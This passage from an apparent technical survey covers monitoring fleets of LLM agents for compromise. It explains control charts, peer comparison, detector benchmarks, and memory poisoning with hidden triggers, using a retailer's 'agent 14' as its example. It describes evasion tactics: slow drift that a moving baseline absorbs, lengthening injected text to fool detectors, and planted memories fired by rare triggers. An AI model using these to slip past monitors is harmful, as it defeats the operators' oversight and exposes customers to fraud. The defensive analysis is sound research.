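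Bridgeford and Helm also offer a test for a whole group that needs fewer resources. It compares the distances between agents across two dates with the distances within each date, then randomly swaps the two dates for each agent to estimate what would happen by chance. In simulations, its detection rate rose from about 50% with ten agents to over 95% with eighty, while its false positive rate stayed near 5%. The retailer could use it as the separate check for shared changes, which peer comparison misses.

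In the Congress study, the agents changed on all three sets of questions, including the questions about candy. Some of these findings may be false alarms, since the researchers accepted a higher false positive rate to avoid about four times as much computation. But an agent whose database keeps growing will normally change, so a test for any change will eventually flag every agent. A more useful test is whether an agent has changed more than usual, which requires a record of how much it usually changes.

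### Fixed and moving baselines

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) build that record for a whole fleet. They use the same map of agents to draw a second map, on which each point is a moment in time. Two moments lie close together if the agents had similar positions at both. In the experiments, this second map has only one dimension, so the state of the fleet at each step is a single number. A control chart raises an alarm when that number is more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

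The simulated fleet has five GPT-4o-mini agents that answer 50 questions. Forty of the questions have fixed correct answers, while the answers to the other ten change from time to time, as a share price does. Each agent starts with the answers to a fifth of the questions. At every step it picks another agent, asks it five questions, and can store the replies in its memory.

The agents need to keep learning. Those that treated their first answers as final soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, while those that favoured recent information did much better. But learning also kept changing the fleet's number, so a fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300 gave repeated false alarms afterwards. A baseline continually recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them.

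The researchers then compromised one of the five agents. From step 400, it sometimes answered the others' questions with a planted phrase, eventually in 75% of its answers. When this share rose within ten steps, the moving baseline produced several alarms in a row. When it rose gradually over a period much longer than the window, the baseline rose with it and the fleet's number stayed mostly within the limits. The gradual change also did more lasting damage, since the other four agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden change but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

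To see how typical these single runs were, Helm and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times each with no turned agent, with a fast change and with a slow change. Running a language model that often would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple rule for when an agent repeats a stored answer. In a side-by-side check, the rule and the language model gave similar results. The slow change caused fewer alarms than the fast one at limits of two, three and five standard deviations. At five, its alarm rate was nearly the same as with no turned agent.

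### How a moving baseline absorbs a change

A short lemma in the paper explains why. Suppose the baseline consists of the last w readings, and the readings are independent and vary in the same way over time. At time t*, all later readings shift by δ. Then, for every t from t* + w onwards,

P(alarm at t) = α

where α is the ordinary false positive rate. Once all w readings in the baseline come from after the change, both the baseline and the current reading have shifted by δ, so their difference is the same as if nothing had happened. The method can detect the change only while the window still contains older readings.

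In practice the signal fades well before that. If a share f of the window comes from after the change, the baseline's average has already moved by fδ. A window that mixes old and new readings is also more spread out, which widens the limits. With noise of standard deviation s, the score is roughly

(1 − f)δ / √(s² + f(1 − f)δ²)

Helm and colleagues use an approximation that leaves out the wider spread. This approximation is reasonable for small shifts but not for large ones. The table shows the full effect for a retailer that checks daily against a 30-day window, after a sudden change four times as large as the noise.

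| Changed days already in the baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the retailer has about two days to notice. It can protect itself against a sudden change by freezing the baseline from the time an alarm sounds until someone has investigated, but this doesn't help if the change is too gradual to set off an alarm.

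A more sophisticated alarm rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the information is missing from the reference. One such rule, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time, so that many days slightly above normal eventually trigger an alarm. Helm and colleagues point out that if the baseline keeps moving, the daily deviations shrink and there is little to add up. If the baseline is fixed, CUSUM also adds up changes from legitimate learning and gives false alarms. They suggest that running it alongside an ordinary chart might still reduce the number of slow changes that both miss. Sharif recommends comparing a 24-hour baseline with a 90-day one, which takes in a longer history but still eventually drops older behavior.

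### The trade-off between learning and security

Helm and colleagues derive a trade-off from this between moving and fixed baselines. A moving baseline tolerates legitimate learning but can miss hostile change if it is slow enough, while a fixed baseline catches slow change but gives false alarms whenever the fleet learns something substantial. They conjecture that no monitoring method can avoid both problems against every attacker.

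The proof covers less than the conjecture. It shows that the two baselines can each fail in a different way, but not that a fixed baseline always catches an attacker. A change that stays within the fixed limits would go unnoticed however long it lasted. The result about moving baselines guarantees an undetected change only up to a certain size and only with enough turned agents. It also assumes independent readings with a stable distribution, which the simulated fleet doesn't produce, according to the paper. The underlying argument is still hard to dispute, because a baseline that drops past data can't be used to detect a difference from the past.

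An appendix extends the experiments to fleets of 100 to 100,000 simulated agents, again using the simple rule instead of a language model. Helm and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times with turned agents and 30 times without, always with a gradual change. They counted an agent as contaminated if its memory held the planted phrase at the end, even if some of its answers were correct.

With 50 questions in circulation, a single compromised agent contaminated every other agent in every fleet tested. In fleets of 1,000 or more, the chart did raise 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as in the clean runs. That difference is real over thousands of readings, but an operator who sees only one fleet would have trouble noticing it.

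With 500 questions, the phrase spread less easily. Ten turned agents contaminated all the others in a fleet of 100, but only 1% in a fleet of 100,000 where each agent had about nine contacts. The spread depended on the proportion of turned agents and the number of contacts rather than the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 whose agents had about 1,000 contacts each, 100 turned agents contaminated 57% of the rest, and there were about a third fewer alarms than in the matching clean runs. The chart covered only a panel of 100 agents in these large fleets, one of them a turned agent. In several other set-ups with widespread contamination, there were too few alarms to show whether the chart had responded at all.

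### Whether peers avoid the trade-off

The retailer lets a baseline move only because its agents' work legitimately changes. If those changes affect all twenty agents, the retailer can use the other nineteen to account for them and keep agent 14's own baseline fixed. This is the combined comparison with a frozen history, and it would show a change in agent 14 however slowly it happened. This is consistent with the conjecture, which is about protection against every attacker, including one who can also change the peers.

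Peer comparison requires legitimate changes to reach all the agents together, and in the five-agent simulation they didn't. When the answer to a question changed, the agent that had started with that question knew the new answer at once, while the others learned it only by asking. Peer comparison could therefore have flagged the best-informed agent as anomalous.

The test also requires that the changed agent not influence its peers, but in this simulation it did. The agents learned by asking one another, so the planted phrase entered the others' memories. Sound agents that retrieved the phrase repeated it about 80% of the time, while the changed agent used it at most 75% of the time. On questions that the phrase had reached, sound agents and the changed agent could look almost the same. As in the earlier example of agents that read one another's notes, the difference between the changed agent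 and its peers shrinks when the peers pick up its behavior.

Other experiments differ on how strongly language-model agents influence one another. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents discuss political topics for ten rounds, with each agent reading all the others' opinions. On a scale from −2 to +2, up to ten agents were fixed at +2, and the rest, the neutral agents, began between −1 and +1. In the discussion of AI safety rules, the neutral agents moved by an average of 0.02 with no fixed agents, 0.25 with two and 1.49 with ten.

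On the other three topics, the neutral agents moved by about 0.7 to 0.8 even without any fixed agents, so the model apparently leaned that way already. With two fixed agents, the extra movement was about 0.35 on vaccines and immigration, but on climate change the neutral agents moved slightly less than without them. With ten, the extra movement was more than 1 on every topic. A comparison between peers would cancel the model's own leaning, since all the agents share it, but it would also cancel much of the fixed agents' influence. The instructions invited the agents to reconsider their opinions in every round, which probably made them easier to sway than agents handling customers' tickets.

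*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found much less influence. Making up to 10% of the agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but the others agreed less often. The rate of consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% in the most affected model, and from 91.4% to 70.4% and from 100% to 83.3% in two others. If peers scatter instead of following, their average would stay roughly the same, but they would vary more, which would make agent 14 harder to tell apart from them.

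*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an adjustable setting to make agents more or less stubborn. Raising the share of committed agents from 5% to 40% moved the majority smoothly on every model. If that pattern is general, even a small number of compromised agents will affect their peers. The retailer can't tell from these results how far its own agents would follow agent 14, but it could find out by giving one test agent a harmless odd habit and watching whether the others adopt it.

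Influence also makes it harder to find the source. The chart that Helm and colleagues tested tracks one number for the whole fleet, so an alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. The retailer would have to test each agent separately after an alarm, and by then several sound agents might also have moved. Regular probes with dated results would help, because the agent that moved first is the natural one to investigate first. Helm and colleagues propose charting each agent's own path on the map, but they expect the same trade-off, along with false alarms from running so many tests.

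The retailer could also keep two or three agents that do the same work and receive the same updates but can't read anything the others write. Agent 14 can't influence them directly, so they remain usable as a reference even if it has changed the rest of the fleet. In the five-agent simulation, an isolated agent would have had no way to learn most of the new answers. Isolation would be much less of a handicap for agents that get their facts from the retailer's own documents, provided nobody has tampered with those documents.

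## Benchmarks in which some agents are attacked

Several research teams have tested whether a detector can identify the compromised agents in a group. The researchers choose which agents to attack, so they can count the detector's mistakes. Usually the agents discuss a question for a few rounds and read one another's replies, while the attacked ones push for a wrong answer or a harmful action.

### Learning from labelled attacks

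*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and message channels as lines between them. After every round, an embedding model turns each agent's messages into a vector, and the messages sent along each line into another. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that send it messages, and calculates the probability that the agent is under attack. If the probability is high, the system cuts the agent's outgoing lines so that the other agents no longer read its messages.

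The network learns from conversations in which the researchers marked the attackers. The researchers used three kinds of attack. Some agents were told to spread wrong answers to multiple-choice and maths questions, some received hostile text through their tools, and some had false messages in their memory.

The training conversations all came from agents running on GPT-4o-mini, but the detector also worked on agents running on other models. Under the memory attack, its accuracy at recognising attackers exceeded 75% in most combinations of model and group layout. A version trained only on groups of eight also worked on groups of 20 to 80. After three rounds in a group of 65, about 51% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers without the defence, and 12% did with it.

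The defence didn't always help. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and were attacked through tools, the share that misbehaved was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it in all four layouts tested.

### Comparing each agent with the group

The retailer probably has no collection of labelled attacks on its own agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need one, because it trains a detector on normal conversations only. It represents each agent by the vector of its latest reply, the average vector of the replies from the agents connected to it, and the average vector of the whole group's replies. During training, *BlindGuard* adds random noise to the vectors of some normal replies, and a small network learns to place normal agents close together and the distorted ones far away.

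To judge a new group, the detector scores agent i by its average similarity to all N agents, with the sign reversed:

s_i = −(1/N) Σ sim(z_i, z_j)

Here z_i is the network's vector for agent i, and the sum runs over every agent j. The agents least similar to the others get the highest scores. The retailer would use almost the same form of peer comparison.

The table compares the two detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked agent scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Each range covers four group layouts, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

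| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard (normal agents only) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions, common-sense questions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Hostile instructions, general knowledge | 0.99 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Hostile instructions, school maths | 0.98–0.99 | 0.60–0.76 |
| Hostile text through tools | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 |
| False memories, common-sense questions | 0.94–0.96 | 0.73–0.76 |
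| The same, after preparing for hostile instructions only | 0.60–0.64 | 0.73–0.79 |

Labels are a great advantage when the attack is familiar. In the last row, where the attack was new to both detectors, most of that advantage disappeared and BlindGuard did better. This row is probably the most relevant to the retailer, which can't know in advance how somebody will attack agent 14.

Miao and colleagues also applied the similarity score directly to the vectors of the agents' replies, without any training. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.75 on false memories, almost as good as the trained version, and 0.66 to 0.78 on hostile instructions, where it beat the trained version in one layout. Much of the signal therefore comes from simply comparing an agent with the rest of its group.

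The choice of reference agents also matters. *SAIGuard* (2026), another proposed defence, describes an older method called PREM, which is based on the assumption that an abnormal agent will differ from its immediate neighbours in the graph. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, PREM scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on hostile instructions with common-sense questions, close to guessing. They point out that an agent colluding with its neighbours can look consistent with them but still differ from the group as a whole.

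These results depend on favourable conditions. All the agents discuss the same question, which works as a shared probe. Exactly three agents are always attacked, and the detector always flags three, so in a sound fleet it would raise three false alarms every time. A variant with a fixed threshold kept attack success about as low in most cases, but it let noticeably more false-memory attacks through in two of the four layouts. The published comparison gives attack success rates, and we can't tell from them how many sound agents the threshold would cut off.

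### As the attacked share grows

Because BlindGuard's tests hold the number of attacked agents at three, they don't show how detection changes as more agents fall. The similarity score itself gives some indication. Suppose k of N agents are compromised and all push the same wrong answer. Let a be the similarity between two agents on the same side, and c the lower similarity between two agents on opposite sides. A compromised agent's score then exceeds a sound agent's by

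(1 − 2k/N)(a − c)

In a group of eight, the gap is 75% of a − c with one compromised agent and 25% with three. It reaches zero with four, and with five the sound agents look like the outliers. If the compromised agents instead differ from one another as much as they differ from the sound ones, then with three of them the gap is 50% of a − c. An attacker who gives all the compromised agents the same false belief is therefore harder to detect than several unrelated attackers.

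This calculation leaves out influence, which narrows the gap further. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a case with three attackers among eight agents. Its detector gave the attackers a risk score of 1 in every round. The five honest agents started at 0, rose to between 0.19 and 0.44 in the second round, and reached between 0.62 and 0.93 in the third. A threshold of 0.5 would have separated the two groups for two rounds and then flagged all eight agents. PropGuard therefore traces suspicious messages back to the earliest harmful ones, and *INFA-Guard* (2026) sorts agents into three classes: attacking, infected and benign. That distinction would help the retailer decide whose memory to examine and whose only to restore.

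In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the share of attacked agents from 0% to 40%. Their method compares the model's internal state at the end of each reply, rather than the messages, with an average taken from replies known to be normal. They report F1 scores, which are high only if both precision and recall are high, of 0.92 to 0.97 across different models, groups of 8 to 80 agents and all the attack shares. But F1 isn't useful when no agents are attacked, so these scores don't measure how often the method would raise false alarms in a group with no attacked agents. They also didn't test groups in which half or more of the agents were attacked.

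In the same paper, the average F1 of graph-based detectors fell from 0.72 when agents spoke in fixed rounds to 0.38 when each agent worked at its own pace, as customer-service agents do. The new method's F1 barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. However, the new method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which an outside provider usually doesn't reveal.

### Ordinary mistakes are harder to find

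*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 detectors on errors that agents made without an attacker while solving simulated escape rooms. About a fifth of all actions were errors. The best detector trained on labelled errors had an AUROC of 0.88, and G-Safeguard reached 0.83. The best detector trained only on normal actions reached 0.70, and language models asked to judge the actions without examples reached at most 0.60.

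Bad planning decisions were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across methods. When one mistake led to others, detectors also tended to miss the first one more often than similar isolated mistakes. For the retailer, this suggests that the most visible fault may occur some steps after its cause.

The agents in the escape rooms had different jobs, such as observing the room or solving the clue, so none had peers in the sense used here. A detector for the retailer's twenty agents could compare each one with its peers, which these detectors couldn't do.

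### Precision when attacks are rare

Benchmarks need enough attacks to measure detection, but a high share of attacks makes detectors look better than they would in use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

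The share matters because precision depends on it. If π is the share of sessions under attack, d the share of attacked sessions that the detector flags, and f its false positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

AUROC doesn't depend on π at all, so a detector can have an impressive AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts.

Abbasi and colleagues demonstrate this with several detectors of their own. One is a simple statistical model that uses the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as session length. They tested it on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions in which some agents obey instructions hidden in what their tools return. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed during training, it flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of unattacked ones. About half the sessions in the test set were attacked, which gives a precision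 of 80%. If only 2% were attacked, precision would fall to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The kind of harmless session matters almost as much. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of legitimate ones that the benchmark's designers had made to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. The retailer might see a legitimate session that looks suspicious when a large customer asks for all its invoices to go to a new accountant.

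The same formula works for a fleet if the operator judges agents instead of sessions. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, two of them compromised, and has a detector that flags 90% of compromised agents and 1% of sound ones. On average it flags 1.8 compromised agents and 10 of the 998 sound ones:

precision = (0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 15%

So about five in six alerts are false, even though the assumed rates are much better than those of the detector above. Catching every compromised agent would raise precision only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 64%, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining compromised agents.

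A precision of 15% may still be good enough, because the operator has only about twelve agents to examine. If each examination takes half an hour, one person could finish in a day. With the rates of Abbasi and colleagues' detector, the operator would have about 193 agents to examine, and fewer than two of them would be compromised.

### New tools and new benchmarks

A detector also has to work on tools it has never seen, since operators keep adding new ones. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools from detectors trained on AgentDrift. The table gives the AUROC of three of these detectors at the smallest and largest shares.

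| What the detector uses | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of behaviour only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Behaviour and the number of calls to each tool | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The ranking reverses completely, and the crossover comes when about half the tool calls involve familiar tools. The false positive rate of the third detector also rises from 4.5% to 74%, mainly because it represents every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder, which it never learned to handle because the placeholder didn't appear in training. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tools in the training data with the placeholder, the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The detector still became less accurate as tools became unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.79 when the tools were least familiar.

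Detectors failed worse when moved to another benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark. All five performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so detectors could learn to tell hijacked AgentDojo sessions from sound ones.

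A detector that read the full text of each session was nearly perfect on AgentDrift, partly because the program that generated the sessions used different wording for each category. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions but in only 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appeared in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in no harmless ones. A detector can therefore score well on either benchmark by recognising wording that comes from how the researchers made the data, while learning very little about how a compromised agent behaves.

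One of the audited detectors scored especially high on AgentDrift. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 and no false alarms on 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted the attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also created the benchmark, and warn that it is artificial and comes from a single generator. They also found that looking up the fictional people and companies in a session is enough to classify 86% of sessions correctly. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the detector's design because the original code wasn't public. Their version had an F1 of 0.973 on the same kind of test, but an AUROC of 0.48 on AgentDojo.

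One detector, AlignmentCheck, did transfer between the benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set, and it needs no training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 with each of two language models. But at a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 10% with one model and 32% with the other, and on AgentDrift it would be 7% and 5%, respectively. Its developers had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, which may have inflated its results there.

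### From single sessions to agents among peers

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested judge each session by itself, without checking what other agents are doing. The precision formula and the need to set thresholds locally apply to any detector, including one that compares agents with their peers.

The failures with new tools and new benchmarks may matter less for peer comparison. If the retailer installs a new refund tool for all twenty agents, a session detector may start flagging all of them. The retailer could compare the number of flags across agents as one more measure, which would cancel the common rise. This wouldn't help if the detector could no longer tell hijacked sessions from sound ones.

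Counting flags by agent could also help detect rare attacks. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents handles 30 tickets a day, and the hijack shows in only one in ten of a compromised agent's tickets. A detector that catches 90% of hijacked tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 305 alerts a day, of which five would be correct. But over a week, an uncompromised agent would collect about two flags and a compromised one about 21. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one uncompromised agent in 10,000 would reach ten flags in a week, so a threshold of ten would separate compromised agents from the rest almost perfectly.

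An agent's flags probably aren't independent from week to week. The results on suspicious-looking sessions suggest that an agent whose customers often make unusual but legitimate requests would be flagged every week. The retailer could compare it with agents that have similar customers, or with its own usual number of flags. None of the experiments above tests this combination, so the calculation is only a reason to test it.

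### Tasks, time and opponents

The tasks in these benchmarks are much more uniform than real work. In most of the group experiments, every agent sees the same multiple-choice or maths question, so a sound agent's answer should resemble the others'. In real work such as customer service, agents can give quite different replies that are all right. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated groups and that more varied settings would be a better test.

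The experiments are also short. The group discussions last about three rounds, and AgentDrift's sessions have three to eleven steps. Slow drift over several months would barely show up in such short records. These tests also cannot show whether a baseline remains valid after a year of new models and tools, or how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they stop reading them.

The attackers mostly follow a fixed script. Miao and colleagues did try two ways of evading BlindGuard. In one, an attacked agent said something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. In the other, attacked agents imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. Neither defeated BlindGuard, and its AUROC against the second was between 0.76 and 0.84. But a determined attacker would revise the second evasion after seeing the detector's scores, which the researchers did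 not do.

Abbasi and colleagues got past other detectors simply by adding 1,200 characters to the text in which the attacker hides instructions. The share of attacked sessions flagged fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that counts tool calls, and from 68% to zero for the one that follows their order. Both had learned that attacked sessions tend to contain short tool outputs, a quirk of the benchmark that an attacker can easily reverse. The researchers edited only recorded sessions, so a live agent might respond differently to the longer text. Of the eleven evaluations they audited, only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

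## Experiments on poisoned memory and hidden triggers

The attacks in those benchmarks take effect within a few messages. Data that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can take much longer, because the agent may not use it until a certain customer or subject comes up weeks later. How much the retailer can learn by comparing its agents then depends on how many of them have the planted data and how often it changes what they do.

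### How planted data gets in and stays

An agent with long-term memory saves notes during one conversation and looks up relevant ones in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on this process into three steps: the agent stores a false note, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. The attacker needs access only to something the agent reads, such as a web page or a shared document, and not to the memory itself.

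They tested the first step with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 15 times on the 200 pairs meant to change an agent's actions. Agents that retrieved a false memory did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that found four ways notes can enter an agent's memory. The agent may save something on request, save it because its standing instructions call for it, condense a long conversation into a summary, or turn a past success into a procedure for next time. Agents that saved and retrieved more were easier to exploit.

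Each half of such an attack can look routine on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an invented example similar to the retailer's. A customer attaches a receipt to a refund request, and tiny text in the file leads the agent to remember that this customer's refunds need no checks. Six weeks later the agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The two logs show only an ordinary ticket and an ordinary refund.

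Attackers can also compromise an agent through its tools. An agent loads its tools' descriptions before it reads its first ticket, so hostile instructions in a description can affect every task. Chu cites an unreviewed analysis of hundreds of open-source tool servers, 5% of which had such instructions.

A false note in agent 14's private memory is selective poisoning, and affects only agent 14 unless that agent passes the note on. A false document in a store that all twenty agents search is shared poisoning. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes products that fall between the two: workplace assistants that collect notes from a whole chat channel, so one member's hijacked account can change the replies everyone else gets.

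### Four cases

There are four cases, because the planted data can be in one agent or in all of them, and it can affect every task or take effect only when triggered.

| Agents with the planted data | It affects every task | It waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 14 | Agent 14 stands out | All twenty look alike until agent 14 meets the trigger |
| All twenty | All twenty change together, so none stands out | All twenty look alike until one meets the trigger, and then only that one looks faulty |

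A comparison with peers clearly shows only the first case, where one agent's behaviour has changed in every task. If all twenty agents have changed in every task, the retailer must compare them with their earlier behaviour or a known-good copy to detect the change.

The last case can mislead. Suppose all twenty agents have read the same false document, and agent 14 is the first to get a ticket with the trigger. Only agent 14 misbehaves, so the retailer searches its memory, restores it from a backup and leaves the document in place. To avoid this mistake, the retailer could give the same ticket to agent 13 in a test environment. If agent 13 misbehaves too, the cause is probably something they share. If it doesn't, the retailer should check agent 14's own memory and settings.

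### A false policy in a shared store

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested shared poisoning with a constant effect in *The Misattribution Gap*. One agent fetched data, a second analysed it, and a third wrote a report. All three searched the same document store, which held 90 genuine policies and one false one. The false policy required reports to include something that privacy rules forbid, such as a customer's or patient's identification number. Of the 70 false policies tested, 65 made the main model break the privacy rules more often than it did without them.

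Agents that read the same store tend to agree because the store returns the documents closest in meaning to a question, so similar questions retrieve the same false policy. Agents built on the same model will probably also interpret that policy the same way. In the three-part model from the statistical argument, the policy's effect becomes part of the shared change, c_t, so subtracting the peers' average removes it.

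The three agents in this experiment had different jobs, so they weren't strictly peers. All three broke the rule with 22 of the 65 policies, two did with 26, and only one did with 17. Comparing them would have identified the right agent with those 17 policies, about a quarter of the total. With the 26, it would have singled out the one agent that was still following the rule. The retailer's agents would probably agree more often, because they do the same job and ask the store similar questions.

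A comparison with output from before the upload would have worked better, because it would have shown compliant output becoming less frequent. In a longer test on 14 of the policies and four models, the rate of compliant output fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was no higher after twenty. The rate didn't fall when the store collected only harmless reports.

The paper's title refers to the possibility that an organisation will blame the model and retrain it. The false policy would then stay in the memory store, and the violations would return. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for finding the cause of a failure to 64 cases, all caused by a false policy. They report in their summary that the model was identified as the cause in all 64, but this is true of only one method. Another identified the model in 32 cases and the memory in the other 32, and the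 third gave an ambiguous result in every case.

In the detailed results, two of the four safety classifiers raised no alarms at any of the 508 checkpoints. The summary also needs correcting here, since it reports no alarms from all four and gives the number of checkpoints as 510. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them, as well as 14% of the false policies on upload. An operator running all four classifiers would therefore have had some warning, but the silence of the other two is still a serious finding because one had been trained specifically on memory poisoning.

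Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model, because either could produce the same outputs. This holds for an auditor who looks only at outputs, but an operator can do more, for example by running the same model without the suspect document.

Their own diagnostic method removes documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task after each removal. It identifies the cause as the first document whose removal stops the violation. This worked in 21 of 24 usable scenarios, and the method flagged no document in 14 harmless ones. The researchers adjusted the experiment over six rounds before getting this result, and two of the earlier rounds had one false alarm each, so the method may do somewhat worse elsewhere. In the three failures, the model kept including patients'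 details even without the false policy, because it was copying earlier reports in the store that included them. Deleting a poisoned document may therefore not be enough if its effects have already spread to other documents the agents wrote.

### A trigger in one task out of 2,000

Planted behaviour is harder to find when it waits for a trigger. Chu calls behavioural monitoring "blind" to such behaviour in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because there is "nothing anomalous to log until the trigger fires". Poisoned memory gives behavioural monitors just as little to detect before then, but it leaves a readable entry that somebody can find. Chu adds that even the triggered response looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. That seems too strong for the retailer, since the mail server logs an e-mail to an unfamiliar address whatever caused it.

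Many memory systems keep only what seems important and rewrite it before saving, which used to block attacks that rely on such triggers. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues planted entries that survived this process. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of attempts when the trigger was present. The agents remained as accurate as before on ordinary requests, so a retailer that measured the quality of its agents' normal work would have seen no change.

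Triggers can be common. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a request to send an e-mail is enough to bring up the planted memory. A customer-service agent would get such requests all day, so the effect would be nearly constant and agent 14 would stand out from its peers.

For a rare trigger, suppose it occurs in one task out of 2,000 and agent 14 handles 100 tasks a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. If triggers arrive at random, the chance of at least one is

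1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 = 78%

So the planted behaviour will probably appear within a month, but only 1.5 times on average. Suppose each task produces one e-mail, and 1 in 100 normally includes a recipient who has no part in the ticket. A sound agent would send about 30 such e-mails a month, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. The trigger raises agent 14's average to about 31.5, which is well within the normal variation.

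The table repeats the calculation for other triggers, assuming that every triggered task produces a stray e-mail. The scoring is the same as in the earlier examples, with an alarm threshold of 3.

| Trigger occurs in one task out of | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Share of stray e-mails | Average score after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost 100% | 5.95% | 27 |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 1.50% | 2.7 |
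| 2,000 | 78% | 1.05% | 0.27 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 1.005% | 0.03 |

Collecting more data barely helps with the rarer triggers. If one task in 2,000 is triggered, the retailer would need about ten years of e-mails before the average score reached 3. Other averages also move very little. At that rate, ten extra tool calls per triggered task would raise agent 14's average by 0.005 calls per ticket, compared with noise of one call in the earlier example.

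The retailer would do better to look for single events that almost never happen in sound agents, such as an e-mail to an address that no agent has used before and that isn't on any ticket. One triggered task is then enough for an alert, but the alert still comes after the first e-mail has gone out, unless the mail system holds such messages until someone checks them.

If all twenty agents have the planted memory, the fleet will meet the trigger about once a day. After 30 days, 15 or 16 agents will probably have met it at least once. Each agent's average will still look normal, but the mail log will show many of them writing to the same new address. Counting how many agents have written to each new address would expose a shared trigger that comparing their averages would miss.

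All this assumes that triggers appear by chance. As *MemPoison* points out, an attacker can also send the trigger directly or put it in a document that the agent will read. Anyone can write to a customer-service agent, so the attacker could wait months and then trigger the planted memory several times in one afternoon.

### When shared probes help

A shared probe can trigger planted behaviour before a real customer does, but only if it resembles the trigger. Many assistants retrieve memories that are close in meaning to the request, so a question on another subject is unlikely to retrieve the planted one. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the whole attack, from storing the false memory to acting on it, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of the assistant's conversation and in up to 66% of tests in which an agent worked on a task related to the false memory. These figures include attempts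 in which the assistant never stored or never retrieved the memory, so an assistant that had stored it would probably show the planted behaviour more often.

If the retailer suspects that someone has tampered with the handling of invoices, a few varied questions about invoices would have a good chance of separating agent 14 from its peers. Twenty questions about opening hours would probably reveal no difference. The retailer should also give the agents a test version of their e-mail tool during questioning, because an agent might describe the correct procedure and then do something else.

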